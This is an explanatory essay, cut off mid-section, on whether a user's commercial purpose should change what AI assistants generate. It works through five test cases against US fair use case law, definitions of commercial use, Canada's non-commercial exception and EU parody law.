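# Whether commercial intent should change what AI systems will generate for users

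## The requests, the possible rules and five test cases

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini write text, draw pictures and compose music. Many requests build on other people's work. A user may want a drawing of a film character, a new chapter for a favourite novel, or a song that sounds like a particular band, and some users say they plan to sell the result. Whether this should change what the assistant produces is partly a question of copyright law. It is also a moral question about profiting from someone else's work, and a practical one, because an assistant usually cannot check what users tell it.

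Suppose two users ask, in the same words, for a picture of a well-known cartoon character running past a row of balloons. One, a parent, says it will be printed on a banner for a child's birthday party. The other, who sells clothing online, says it will be printed on T-shirts. Should they get different answers?

The seller has a commercial purpose, meaning a plan to gain money or business advantage from the output. The assistant receives only a stated purpose, which is whatever the user says about the intended use.

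### What copyright protects

Copyright gives the author of a work, or whoever has since acquired the rights, control over certain uses of it. In the United States, section 106 of the U.S. Code's *Title 17—Copyrights* lists the owner's exclusive rights, including the rights to copy the work, prepare derivative works from it and distribute copies to the public. The owner may also authorise others to do these things, usually through a licence.

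These rights are independent. The House of Representatives committee report on the 1976 Act, printed beneath the section in the Code, gives the examples of a printer who infringes by making copies without selling any and a retailer who infringes by selling copies that someone else made. Drawing the cartoon character therefore engages the rights to copy and to adapt, whether the parent or the seller asks for it. Selling the shirts also engages the right of distribution.

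The owner controls the particular words, notes, lines and colours that the author chose, but not the ideas they express. Anyone may write a novel about a school for young magicians, but the pupils, scenes and sentences of an existing novel belong to its author. According to the House report, even a work that departs widely from the original infringes if it takes the author's expression. US courts ask whether the two works are "substantially similar". Creative Commons' *The Complex World of Style, Copyright, and Generative AI*, a 2023 explainer from the non-profit that publishes free copyright licences, divides that test into two parts: comparing the works' objective features and judging the impression they would make on an ordinary person.

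A cartoon character may be protected by copyright in its own right, apart from any single drawing of it, in which case a new pose or background makes no difference. The law firm Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright*, a review of the case law up to July 2026, ranks pictures of fictional characters as the riskiest outputs. A recognisable depiction may infringe even when nobody can trace it to one image in the training data. Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Copyright Suit Against Chinese AI Developer Advances* (2026) reports that in May 2026 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss a suit by Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. over the near-perfect likenesses of their characters that the Hailuo AI program can generate. The judge found the claims plausible but did not decide whether the studios are right.

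Taking expression without a licence is not always unlawful. Section 106 is subject to limits and exceptions in the sixteen sections that follow it. The best known is fair use, a US doctrine under which courts weigh four statutory factors to decide whether an unlicensed use is permitted. Other countries have their own exceptions and tests for infringement. Clifford Chance thinks AI outputs raise no new legal question on this point, because a court compares the output with the work allegedly copied, as it would for a hand-drawn picture.

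### Three kinds of request

Requests that draw on existing works differ in how much they take.

In **verbatim copying**, the user wants an existing work, such as the lyrics of a song, the text of a news article or a still from a film. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 3* (pre-publication version, May 2025) reports that users have obtained near-exact film stills, characters and news text from generative AI. The Office considers such outputs likely to infringe the right to copy and, where they adapt the original, the right to prepare derivative works.

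A **derivative work** is a new work that takes protected expression from an earlier one, such as a sequel or a drawing of a known character. The U.S. Code defines the term broadly, to include translations, musical arrangements, dramatisations, abridgments and any other form in which someone may recast, transform or adapt a work. Under the House report, the new work must incorporate some portion of the old one, so a detailed commentary on a novel or a piece of music inspired by it would not normally infringe.

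The legal line between a copy and a derivative work is loose, and the rights to make them overlap. In their June 2025 lawsuit against the image generator Midjourney, Disney and Universal described its pictures of their characters as both copies and derivative works, according to a summary by the European Audiovisual Observatory. The overlap matters little here because the copyright owner holds both rights. The banner and the T-shirt design are new pictures of an existing character, so the term derivative work fits them well enough.

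**Stylistic imitation** means making a new work in another creator's manner without copying that creator's particular expression. Copyright generally allows this. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (July 2024) explains that the law does not protect style as a separate element of a work, and that in most cases an artist's style would be hard to define apart from a particular work. Creative Commons gives the example of grunge, the rock music of the early 1990s. Nirvana, Pearl Jam and Silverchair all used heavy guitars and intense vocals, and copyright covers each band's songs but not the sound they shared. Requests for stylistic imitation are common. Creative Commons cites a magazine report that users had entered the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy illustrator, into the image generator Stable Diffusion at least 93,000 times.

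Style and expression are harder to separate than these definitions suggest. In *Steinberg v. Columbia Pictures*, a federal court in New York called style one ingredient of expression. In *Williams v. Gaye*, an appeals court upheld a verdict that Robin Thicke and Pharrell Williams had copied Marvin Gaye's "Got to Give It Up" in "Blurred Lines". The dissenting judge objected that the majority had let the Gaye family copyright a musical style, which the majority denied. Creative Commons concludes that similarity of style can count towards substantial similarity but cannot establish it alone.

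A request may also mix the categories. A user who asks for Spider-Man as Jack Kirby would have drawn him is asking for both a protected character and an unprotected style. Even when a prompt asks only for something "in the style of" an artist, the Copyright Office notes that the output may include protected elements of a particular work, in which case copyright may apply. The category of a request therefore depends on what the system generates, though the wording is a guide.

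The Office points to laws other than copyright that bear on imitation: the federal rules against passing off one's goods as another's, unfair competition law, and state rights of publicity, which protect a person's identity from unauthorised commercial use. A user who trades on an artist's name may face legal trouble even if copyright does not protect the artist's style.

### Four possible rules

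The provider, the company that runs the assistant and is responsible for its conduct, could instruct it to follow any of four rules. Here is how each rule would apply to the cartoon picture.

| Rule | Parent with a banner | Seller with T-shirts | User who mentions no use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help everyone | Picture | Picture | Picture |
| Refuse everyone | No picture | No picture | No picture |
| Help unless the user states a commercial purpose | Picture | No picture | Picture |
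| Same output, different advice | Picture | Picture, with a note that selling the shirts may require a licence | Picture, perhaps with a general note |

Helping everyone and refusing everyone are both purpose-blind rules, under which the same request gets the same answer whatever use the user states. An assistant that refuses everyone can still offer an original character instead, as Anthropic's assistant does for a birthday banner in an example from its standing instructions, *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

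Under a purpose-conditional rule, the assistant gives or withholds the picture according to the purpose the user states. Its effect depends heavily on how it treats users who state no purpose. If the assistant refuses only when the user states a commercial purpose, a user who mentions no use gets the picture. A stricter version would require the user to state a private purpose first.

Under the same-output, different-advice rule, the assistant generates the same picture whatever the user's purpose. The seller's remark changes only the accompanying text. The assistant might explain that the character has an owner, that the law can treat a private banner and a line of merchandise differently, or where to ask about a licence.

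A provider could apply different rules to different kinds of request. For example, it could refuse verbatim copying to all users, help all users with stylistic imitation, and consider the user's stated purpose only for derivative works. A rule that seems sensible for a drawing of a known character may seem odd for a chapter in another writer's style, because the user may not be copying anything that anyone owns.

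### Five test cases

The cases below vary the kind of request and the kind of purpose.

- **Case A, the banner.** A parent asks for a picture of a known cartoon character to print on a banner for a child's birthday. The picture is a derivative work. The parent plans a single copy for a party at home and expects no money from it.

- **Case B, the T-shirts.** An online seller asks for the same picture, in the same words, to print on T-shirts. The output is identical to the one in case A, so any difference in treatment has to come from the purpose.

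- **Case C, the novelist.** A writer who publishes her own books asks for a chapter in the style of a living author. The plot and characters are hers, and she will sell the novel. Her purpose is as commercial as the T-shirt seller's, but the request is for stylistic imitation. It differs from an example that the Authors Guild, an organisation of American writers, gave the Copyright Office: someone had used generative AI to write the last two novels of George R. R. Martin's *A Song of Ice and Fire*. To continue a series is to take its characters and story, which would make the result a derivative work. The Guild's complaint extends to case C all the same, since it objects to the sale of mimicries as such.

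- **Case D, the advertisement.** A firm asks for a parody of a hit song to promote its product. The parody has to take enough of the song for listeners to recognise it, so it is a derivative work, though one that an exception might excuse. The firm sells neither the song nor the parody. Its money comes from whatever the advertisement promotes.

- **Case E, the fan-fiction writer.** A writer asks for help with a story about another author's characters. She posts her stories free of charge on a site that links to her donation page. The story is a derivative work and the purpose is mixed. The U.S. Code defines "financial gain" to include the mere expectation of receiving anything of value, which a donation page would seem to satisfy. Yet no reader has to pay, and she might write the same stories without it.

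### What the assistant has to go on

An assistant has the request and the rest of the conversation to work from. In case B, that includes the remark about T-shirts if the seller makes it. Some products also supply information from outside the conversation. Anthropic lists a search of past chats, a memory built from chat history, and user-written preferences among Claude's features. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for August state that memory is on by default for its Free, Pro and Max plans and off by default for Team and Enterprise organisations. A user who asked last week how to price T-shirts might therefore request a cartoon character today without mentioning the shop, and still give Claude a hint of it. The hint is weak evidence because the shop may sell something else, the picture may really be for a birthday, and users can edit or delete any item in the memory.

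Additional context of this kind still comes mostly from the user. Anthropic acknowledges, in a passage of its instructions about users' mental states and motives, that Claude's understanding of a situation depends on the user's input, which Claude cannot verify. A parent has no practical way to prove in a chat that a party will take place, and if a seller doesn't mention a shop, the assistant has nothing to check.

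An assistant also cannot know how the user will later use the output, because that use has not happened yet. In Bloomberg Government's *Disney's Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation*, intellectual property lawyer Randall K. McCarthy argued, in relation to the Midjourney suit, that a machine's output does not show what the user will do with it, and that users can alter a picture before they treat it as finished. McCarthy was discussing what a studio would have to prove in court, but an assistant has less to go on than a court because it must answer before there is any conduct to examine. The T-shirt seller may drop the plan after learning the price of a licence, and the parent may start taking orders after getting compliments on the banner.

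## What counts as a commercial purpose

A provider that wants its assistant to treat commercial requests differently has to decide which requests are commercial. US courts consider whether a use is commercial as part of the first fair use factor, but they have not settled on one definition, according to legal scholar Stav Zeitouni's *A Theory of Noncommerciality in Fair Use* (2025). In some decisions they focus on what the user gains, and in others on what the copyright owner loses.

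The word has at least four meanings:

- By actor, a use is commercial if a business makes it and non-commercial if a private person does.
- By transaction, a use is commercial if someone pays for this particular copy.
- By motive, a use is commercial if the user is aiming at gain.
- By benefit, a use is commercial if the user gets something that people normally pay for.

The everyday idea of a commercial purpose is closest to the motive definition, but it leaves open how important money must be as a motive.

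### The actor and the transaction

The actor and transaction definitions each depend on an observable fact, but they often give different results. An example is *ASTM v. UpCodes*, which the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided in April 2026. A for-profit company had put another organisation's building standards online, where anyone with a free account could read them. The company charged only for premium features and automation tools, so the use was commercial under the actor definition but not under the transaction definition.

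The trial judge had called it "largely noncommercial". The Third Circuit considered the company's for-profit status relevant but not decisive, and accepted that free standards might attract paying customers. It gave that indirect benefit less weight than direct profit and concluded that the question did little to help either side.

Copyhype's *Should fair use give an advantage to certain business models?*, a commentary on the ruling, objects that free access is often part of a business strategy. Many online services charge nothing for content and earn money from advertising, data or upgrades. A strict transaction definition would oddly treat a video with advertisements as noncommercial because the viewer pays nothing, even though the maker earns money from the audience. Copyhype would instead ask whether the defendant used the copyrighted material as an input into a profit-seeking enterprise.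 That test covers the video, but it also covers nearly everything a company does, which makes it almost the same as the actor definition.

In both definitions the actor is the user. The provider is usually a business too, and courts have considered the position of paid intermediaries in cases about copy shops.

### The customary price

The most frequently cited test comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises* (1985). The magazine *The Nation* had obtained the unpublished memoirs of former President Gerald Ford. It printed excerpts about his pardon of Richard Nixon before *Time* could publish the excerpts it had licensed. *Time* then cancelled its article and withheld $12,500.

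*The Nation* argued that news reporting is not purely commercial. The U.S. Supreme Court replied that a use is commercial if the user stands to profit from exploiting the material "without paying the customary price", even if money is not the only motive. *The Nation* could have bid for the excerpts, as *Time* had done.

The test therefore has two parts: the user makes a profit and hasn't paid for a licence. The T-shirt seller meets both by selling the shirts without a merchandise licence. The parent with the banner hasn't paid for a licence either, but makes no profit unless saving money counts as profit.

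At least one court has taken roughly that view. In a 2001 decision on the file-sharing service Napster, which Zeitouni discusses, the Ninth Circuit held that repeated copying to avoid buying authorised copies was commercial, although the users were not selling anything. Under the benefit definition, applied strictly, a parent who has an assistant draw a party banner instead of buying a licensed one is making a commercial use.

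The Eleventh Circuit rejected the argument that avoiding a fee makes a use commercial in *Cambridge University Press v. Patton*, a dispute over course readings that university teachers had posted online for their students. The court noted that every unlicensed use saves the user a possible fee, so on this view no use could ever be non-profit. Relying on the customary price is also circular. If a use is fair, the owner has no right to charge for it, so a court cannot identify an unpaid price until it has decided whether the use is fair.

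A provider could avoid the circularity by asking only whether someone actually sells licences for the use in question. But that test would let owners decide which uses are commercial, because they can offer licences for uses that don't need one.

### Gain without a sale

A company can also benefit from a copy that it never sells or shows to a customer. The leading case is *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco*, which the Second Circuit decided in 1994. Patry's *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco, Inc* (1995) recounts how six publishers of scientific journals sued the oil company over photocopies its researchers had made. To avoid searching the files of some 500 scientists, the two sides agreed to examine those of one, picked at random. He was a chemical engineer who had obtained copies of eight complete articles from a catalysis journal to keep for reference.

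Texaco argued that the court should look at the use and not at the user. The judges agreed in principle but would not ignore that Texaco was a for-profit company. It gained at least some indirect economic advantage from the photocopies, which the court said could be seen as another "factor of production" in developing profitable products. The judges saw no obvious reason why Texaco should get the copies without paying the publishers, especially as a clearing house already sold photocopying licences. They also objected to the scale of the practice. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case, *Am. Geophysical Union v. Texaco, Inc*, describes the copying as part of a systematic process that multiplied copies while avoiding payment.

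The court left open whether an individual could copy articles for personal research. The same eight photocopies might have been lawful if the engineer had been a professor or an independent scientist. Patry, who had represented the publishers early in the case, thought parts of the opinion still defined commercial use too narrowly because they stressed large revenues earned directly from the copying. In his view, a use can be commercial even when the gain is small, indirect or speculative.

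An office worker who asks an assistant for a cartoon character to brighten an internal slide deck is in a similar position to the engineer. No customer will see the slide, but the presentation serves the business. But the Third Circuit cites a 2010 decision in which another appeals court found "no clear-cut commercial purpose" in a football team's display of an old logo at its headquarters. Zeitouni reports that in the same decision, the court treated the team's highlight films containing the same logo as commercial, partly because teams customarily license their logos for commercial products.

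The slide deck probably falls between the logo on the wall and the articles in the laboratory. A slide that trains the sales staff contributes more to revenue than decoration does, but a joke on the title page may contribute nothing.

### The main intention

Creative Commons wrote the best-known definition based on motive. Three of its six licences allow others to use a work only for non-commercial purposes. Its guide to the term, *NonCommercial interpretation*, defines a non-commercial use as one "not primarily intended for or directed towards commercial advantage or monetary compensation."

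The Creative Commons definition of non-commercial use includes the word "primarily" because no activity is completely separate from commerce, so only the main purpose counts. The user's identity doesn't determine whether a use is commercial, since a company may use a work non-commercially and a charity may use one commercially. Creative Commons chose not to list permitted and forbidden uses, which it considers impossible. It reports that there seem to be few actual disputes over the meaning, and says a study of the term supports this.

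A charity might want to sell mugs with the cartoon character on them to pay for hospital equipment. Whether its motive is commercial depends on whether the gain has to be private. Earlier versions of the licences referred to "private monetary compensation", but Creative Commons removed the word "private" in version 4.0, explaining that it was irrelevant and potentially confusing and that the meaning stayed the same. Under the current wording, the mugs look commercial because the charity makes them to sell, whatever the proceeds pay for.

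The definitions differ more sharply on barter. Swapping copyrighted works over a file-sharing network does not breach the NonCommercial licences as long as no compensation changes hands, though Creative Commons calls this a specific exception and not a general rule of barter. In US criminal law, however, U.S. Congress' *No Electronic Theft (NET) Act* (1997) defines "financial gain" to include receiving other copyrighted works. Under the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual*, a trade can meet the requirement of commercial advantage or private financial gain even if nobody pays.

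The licences also differ from fair use law in how they treat intention. Creative Commons calls its definition "intent-based". The Third Circuit, following a 2023 Supreme Court decision, judged the purpose of UpCodes' copying by what the company did with the standards, not by its subjective intent. An assistant cannot judge a use that way, because it has to answer before the use takes place.

### The five cases compared

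The table applies the four definitions to the test cases. The benefit column uses the broad version, in which saving a fee is enough.

| Case | Actor: is the user a business? | Transaction: does anyone pay for the copy? | Motive: is gain the main aim? | Benefit: does the user get something normally paid for? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Birthday banner | No | No | No | Yes, if licensed banners are on sale |
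| B. T-shirts | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C. Novel in a living author's style | Unclear: an individual who is her own publisher | Yes | Yes | No, if the chapter takes only the style |
| D. Parody in an advertisement | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, unless the parody needs no licence |
| E. Fan fiction with a donation page | No | No: readers need not pay | Probably not | Unclear: depends on whether owners license such stories |

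Only the T-shirt seller is clearly commercial under every definition. Defining commercial purpose by motive includes the novelist but not the parent. Defining it by benefit does the reverse, because the parent saves the price of a licensed banner, while the novelist needs no licence to imitate a style. A provider that adopted the benefit definition to protect authors from commercial imitation would therefore refuse the parent's birthday banner and write the novelist's chapter.

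The transaction definition misses the advertisement, even though the firm commissions it purely to make sales.

The fan-fiction writer's donation page raises a question similar to one on which two courts disagreed in *Hachette v. Internet Archive*. The Internet Archive, a non-profit, lent scans of printed books for free. According to Zeitouni, the trial court found this commercial because the Archive used its website to attract members, seek donations and improve its standing among libraries. The Archive also received a payment when a reader clicked through to a bookseller and bought a used copy. In 2024 the Second Circuit considered the link between the scans and the money too weak and called the use non-commercial, although it ruled against the Archive on other grounds. The writer's use may be somewhat harder to call non-commercial, since a reader who enjoyed a story may well donate because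 of it.

Reputation is harder still to classify. An illustrator might make an unpaid picture of the cartoon character for a portfolio, hoping to attract clients. In *Weissmann v. Freeman*, a 1989 case about academic plagiarism, the Second Circuit counted professional recognition as profit because it leads to promotion and tenure. In the Internet Archive case, the same court limited that idea to the direct benefits of presenting another person's work as one's own, reasoning that otherwise almost any non-profit that improved its reputation through its work would be commercial. The *Weissmann* rule would probably not apply to an illustrator who openly presents the picture as a version of a famous character. But the picture could easily count as commercial under the Creative Commons wording, because finding clients is a commercial advantage and may be the main reason for making it.

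### Why the definition has to be explicit

Suppose a provider tells its assistant not to draw protected characters for commercial use but doesn't define the term. If the assistant classifies requests by actor, based on whether the user represents a business, it refuses to illustrate an office worker's slide but helps a hobbyist who sells prints at a weekend market. If it classifies them by transaction, based on whether something will be sold, it does the reverse. The actor definition would also allow a charity's request for a mug design and refuse a gift shop's, even if the mugs were identical and sold at the same price.

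The instruction doesn't specify which meaning to use, so the assistant may also choose differently from one conversation to the next. Two employees who want the same slide could get different answers because one wrote "for my company" and the other wrote "for a presentation". Better judgement would not fully solve this, because an assistant often has only a single sentence to go on. The courts in the Internet Archive case had the evidence and arguments of both sides and still disagreed about whether the lending was commercial.

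A provider could write its own definition, for example by calling a use commercial whenever the user expects money from the copy or from something the copy promotes. This would cover the T-shirts, the novel, the advertisement, the charity mugs, the video with advertisements and the portfolio piece, but not the birthday banner or most internal slides. The provider would still have to decide whether donations count, and some people would think the definition harsh on the charity, but users in the same position would face the same rule.

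Even a precise definition of commercial purpose has to be applied at a particular moment, and a user's purpose can change afterward. Someone might ask an AI assistant to draw cartoon characters for their living room wall. A year later a visitor offers to buy a print, and within a few months the user is selling prints at a market stall.

Under the transaction definition, the print on the hobbyist's wall is non-commercial and each print sold is commercial, though all of them come from the same file. Under the motive definition, the original request was honest and non-commercial, and only the later plan to sell is commercial. Under the actor definition, it is hard to say when the hobbyist became a commercial user, since that might happen with the first sale, with regular sales or when the hobbyist registers a business. Under the broad benefit definition, the use was commercial from the start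 because the hobbyist avoided a licence fee.

A licence can deal with this because its conditions apply to every use. Someone with a NonCommercial licence for a picture may hang it up today but must ask for further permission before selling prints next year. The condition also covers adaptations. If a video uses a song under such a licence, nobody may use the video as a whole commercially without further permission, unless an exception to copyright applies.

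An assistant decides whether to generate a picture only once, before any of these uses. Patry saw a similar difficulty with photocopies. Researchers often cannot know in advance whether they will use an article, so it may be impossible to judge a copy by its eventual use. The hobbyist could have answered every question about purpose truthfully on the day of the request, and the assistant would still have supplied the stock for a market stall.

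## What commercial purpose changes in the law

A court could excuse a hobbyist for printing an image to hang at home but not for selling prints from the same file at a market. A copyright owner's rights to copy and adapt a work apply whether or not anyone pays, so a sale is rarely what makes copying an infringement. Commercial purpose matters mostly when the user relies on an exception to copyright, and its weight varies widely between exceptions. Under US fair use, it counts against the user but doesn't settle the case. In Canada, it rules out an exception that would otherwise cover a good deal of home-made work. In trademark law and the laws protecting people's voices and faces, commercial use can be part of what makes an act unlawful.

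### The four fair use factors

Section 107 of the US Copyright Act lists four factors that a court must consider when a user claims fair use:

- the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial or for non-profit education;
- the nature of the copyrighted work, where creative works usually get more protection than factual ones;
- how much of the work the user took, and how important that part was;
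- the effect of the use on the potential market for the work or on its value.

The California Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence and Copyright* (2025), a background paper for a committee hearing, stresses that courts weigh the four fair use factors together. Whether a use is commercial therefore does not by itself determine whether it is fair.

For the cartoon picture, the second and third factors are the same for the parent and the seller, because the character is highly creative and the banner takes as much of it as the T-shirt does. The first and fourth may differ, since the seller wants to make money and the shirts compete with licensed ones.

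The parent's banner costs the owner one sale at most, but under the fourth factor courts also ask what would happen if many people did the same. An assistant that drew the character for every parent who asked could reduce sales of licensed party goods even though no parent made any money. Market harm and commercial purpose often occur together, but a court can find either without the other.

### From a presumption to one consideration

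The Supreme Court once gave commercial purpose much more weight than it does now. In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), film studios sued the maker of the Betamax home video recorder because its customers were taping television programmes. The Court ruled 5–4 that taping a programme to watch later was fair use. It said commercial copying should be presumed unfair and private, non-commercial copying presumed fair, so the studios had to prove likely harm. Lower courts went on to apply the presumption against commercial use, although the Court had not needed it to decide the case because the people taping at home sold nothing.

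Ten years later the Court considered a plainly commercial use. The rap group 2 Live Crew had asked the publisher Acuff-Rose for permission to parody Roy Orbison's "Oh, Pretty Woman" and offered to pay. The publisher refused, but the group released its version anyway. An appeals court relied on the *Sony* presumption to rule against the group.

In *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* (1994), the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling. The statute lists news reporting, criticism, teaching and research as examples of possible fair use, and people in the United States generally do these things for profit. A presumption against commercial use would therefore count against most of these examples. The Court instead asked how "transformative" the new work was, meaning how far it had a further purpose or a different character from the original. A work's commercial nature matters less the more transformative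 the work is.

The Court distinguished parody from satire by whether the new work comments on the work it borrows from. A parody does, so it has to borrow something. A satire that uses a song to mock something else could have used another song or none, so it needs a separate justification for borrowing. When the new work does not comment on the original, its commercial nature counts for more.

*Campbell* is also relevant to case D, the parody in an advertisement. The Court remarked in passing that using a copyrighted work to advertise a product, even in a parody, deserves less indulgence than selling the parody for its own sake, and that a single performance by school pupils deserves more than either. The remark is not a rule about advertising, and "less indulgence" falls well short of a ban, but it means a firm's lawyers could not simply rely on 2 Live Crew's success. That success was also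 incomplete, because the Court sent the case back for more evidence on the market for rap versions and the parties settled.

The Court was more explicit in *Google v. Oracle* (2021), explaining that a commercial purpose does not necessarily weigh against fair use, though a non-commercial one weighs in its favor, because many ordinary fair uses are commercial. Google had copied about 11,500 lines of code from the Java platform so that programmers who knew Java could write applications for its Android phones. Android earned Google a great deal of money, and nobody disputed that the use was commercial, but the Court found it fair by six votes to two. The case is a weak guide to cartoon characters, however, because the Court relied heavily on the functional nature of the code.

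### The Warhol case and its two licence fees

The Supreme Court returned to commercial purpose in *Andy Warhol Foundation for Visual Arts, Inc. v. Goldsmith* (2023). Justia reproduces the official summary and the opening of the opinion, which describe the facts. In 1981 *Newsweek* hired the photographer Lynn Goldsmith to take pictures of Prince, then a rising musician. She kept the rights to a black-and-white studio portrait.

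Three years later *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 for permission to use that portrait once, as a reference for an illustration. The magazine hired Andy Warhol, who made a purple silkscreen for the November 1984 issue. Warhol then made 15 more works from the same photograph without telling her.

When Prince died in 2016, the magazine's parent company, Condé Nast, asked the Andy Warhol Foundation about reusing the 1984 illustration. After learning of the other pictures, Condé Nast chose an orange one for the cover of a commemorative issue. It paid the foundation $10,000 and Goldsmith nothing. She learned of the series when she saw the cover. After she complained, the foundation sued for a declaration that it had not infringed her copyright, and she counterclaimed.

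The trial court ruled for the foundation, but the appeals court ruled for Goldsmith on all four factors. The foundation asked the Supreme Court to review only the first factor and lost by seven votes to two.

The majority reasoned that Goldsmith's photograph and the foundation's licensed picture had substantially the same purpose, because both were portraits of Prince that magazines used to illustrate stories about him. It also found that the foundation's use was commercial, because the foundation had sold a licence, even though it is a non-profit organisation. Something else might have outweighed either point, but the Court found nothing that did. The foundation argued that Warhol had given the portrait a new meaning by turning a vulnerable person into an icon. The Court replied that many derivative works add new meaning, so if that were enough, copyright owners would lose their right to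 control adaptations.

The ruling covers only the 2016 licence. The Court expressed no opinion on the creation, display or sale of the original pictures. Joel Wachs, the foundation's president, disagreed with the outcome but welcomed the clarification that the decision did not question the legality of Warhol's making the series in 1984 (The Art Newspaper, 2023). SCOTUSblog also described the ruling as narrow and noted that it does not keep Warhol's art out of museums. In a concurring opinion, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that showing the picture in a non-profit museum or printing it in a for-profit book about twentieth-century art might well be fair use.

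So the same image may be unlawful on a magazine cover and lawful in an art book, even though both are sold. The book would discuss the picture as art, while the magazine used it for a purpose Goldsmith's photograph could have served. *Putting the Use Back in Fair Use*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, highlights the Court's statement that the same copying may be fair for one purpose but not another.

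Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, thought the majority had let a licensing deal outweigh Warhol's creativity. She warned that the decision would "stifle creativity of every sort" (Associated Press, *Supreme Court rules against Andy Warhol in copyright case with Prince photo*, 2023). Her criticism has some force for artists who heavily rework a picture and then license the result to the same kind of buyer, but less for the T-shirt seller in case B, who does not rework the character at all. The seller would be paid for decorating clothing with a popular character, which is what licensed shirts do.

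*Warhol* doesn't make the parent's banner transformative either, because a licensed party banner has the same purpose. If the parent has a good fair use claim, it is because the use is private and has little effect on the market, not because of anything in the picture.

### How often commercial users win

Leading cases can give a misleading picture of ordinary ones. US federal courts published 579 opinions between 1978 and 2019 that made substantial use of the four factors. The table covers opinions that decided the question and survived appeal, and excludes dissents and concurrences.

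| What the court found | Opinions | Share that held the use fair |
|---|---|---|
| The use was commercial | 233 | 37% |
| The use was non-commercial (since *Sony*) | 47 | 77% |
| The use was transformative (since *Campbell*) | 78 | 96% |
| The use was not transformative (since *Campbell*) | 101 | 6% |

More than a third of commercial users won, and nearly a quarter of non-commercial users lost. Whether a use was commercial matters, but whether it was transformative predicts the outcome much better. In a statistical model that holds the courts' other findings constant, a finding that the use was commercial cuts the odds of fair use to about a third, and a finding that it was non-commercial roughly triples them. A finding that it was transformative multiplies them by about 90.

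Parody is the clearest example of a commercial use that courts excuse. In the same period, courts accepted a parody as fair use in 23 cases, and 20 of those parodies were commercial.

After the Supreme Court rejected the *Sony* presumption in *Campbell*, 37 opinions still cited it in its original form without acknowledging the rejection, 26 of them after 2005. A cautious provider could therefore find recent judicial language that makes commercial use look worse than the Supreme Court says it is.

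These figures cover only disputes that went to court. Owners seldom sue parents over party decorations, so the 47 non-commercial opinions are weak evidence of how a court would treat case A. The figures also predate *Warhol*, which made it harder to call a work transformative merely because it has a new meaning. A count of later opinions might show commercial users losing more often.

None of these opinions concerns a picture that a user asked an AI assistant to make. As of July 2026, Clifford Chance found no final US decision on liability in the AI copyright litigation, even at first instance. In England, the claimants in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* dropped their complaint about outputs before the trial ended, so the court did not rule on it. A Munich court held in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that OpenAI's models had memorised song lyrics and could reproduce them almost word for word, but its judgment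 did not clearly separate liability for training, for using the model and for generating outputs. For now, the likely treatment of the five test cases has to be inferred from older rules.

### Canada's non-commercial exception

Some countries give purpose a larger role. Section 29.21 of the Government of Canada's *Copyright Act* (1985), which dates from 2012, lets an individual use an existing published work to create a new one. The individual may then use the new work, let a member of the household use it, or authorise an intermediary such as a video site to distribute it. Four conditions apply:

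- The use or distribution must be solely for non-commercial purposes.
- The individual must name the source and its creator, if the source gives a name and it is reasonable to do so.
- The individual must have had reasonable grounds to believe that the existing work, or the copy used, did not infringe copyright.
- The new work must not have a substantial adverse effect, financial or otherwise, on the exploitation of the existing work or on its actual or potential market. In particular, it must not be a substitute for it.

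The T-shirt seller fails the first condition, and neither creativity nor credit to the artist can make up for that. Under fair use, by contrast, courts weigh a commercial purpose along with the other factors.

The word "solely" also makes the condition stricter than the Creative Commons definition, under which only the primary purpose counts. The fan-fiction writer in case E could have a mainly non-commercial purpose and still lose the exception because of her donation page. The website is in a different position because the conditions concern the individual's purpose in authorising distribution, and the Act's definition of an intermediary does not exclude companies that make money from advertising.

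The parent meets the first condition, but a private purpose is not enough. If licensed banners of the character are on sale, the owner could argue that the homemade one substitutes for them, though a court might not consider one banner a substantial harm.

The exception also may not cover some AI-generated work, because it applies only if copyright subsists in the new work, and Canadian copyright requires someone to have exercised skill and judgment. A parent who types one sentence and accepts the first picture may not have done enough. Oddly, the wording could therefore protect a parent who draws the character by hand, even badly, but not one who asks an assistant to draw it.

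### Private copying, parody and pastiche in the EU

EU law contains both kinds of exception, one that depends on a private purpose and one that does not.

The 2001 copyright directive allows member states to make an exception for copies that a natural person makes for private use and for ends that are "neither directly nor indirectly commercial". Rightsholders must receive fair compensation, which many countries collect through a levy on recording devices and blank media. The word "indirectly" would probably exclude an office worker's slide as well as the seller's shirts. In *ACI Adam* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the exception does not cover copies made from an unlawful source, even if they are for private use.

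The exception for caricature, parody and pastiche has no such condition. In *Deckmyn* (2014), a case about a Flemish politician's calendar whose cover imitated a well-known comic book, the Court held that a parody must evoke an existing work while being noticeably different from it, and must express humour or mockery. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that these are the only essential characteristics. A parody need not be about the work it borrows from, so European law protects some satire that is harder to defend under *Campbell*. National courts must still strike a fair balance between the parodist's freedom of expression and the owner's interests.

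Before that ruling, Belgian courts had refused to protect parodies used only for commercial goals, such as product advertising, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *The concept of parody and the legitimate interests of parodists* (2014). The Court did not include this restriction in its definition of parody, but the calendars were free and nobody had asked the Court about sales or advertising. The advertiser in case D can cite the definition, while the song's owner can still argue that commercial use should affect the balance.

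An April 2026 ruling is more directly useful because it involved a commercial record. In 1997 the producers of the song "Nur mir" looped about two seconds of rhythm from "Metall auf Metall", a 1977 track by the German band Kraftwerk. The litigation over that sample, *Pelham*, lasted more than 20 years. The latest question was whether the sample could count as pastiche under an exception Germany introduced in 2021.

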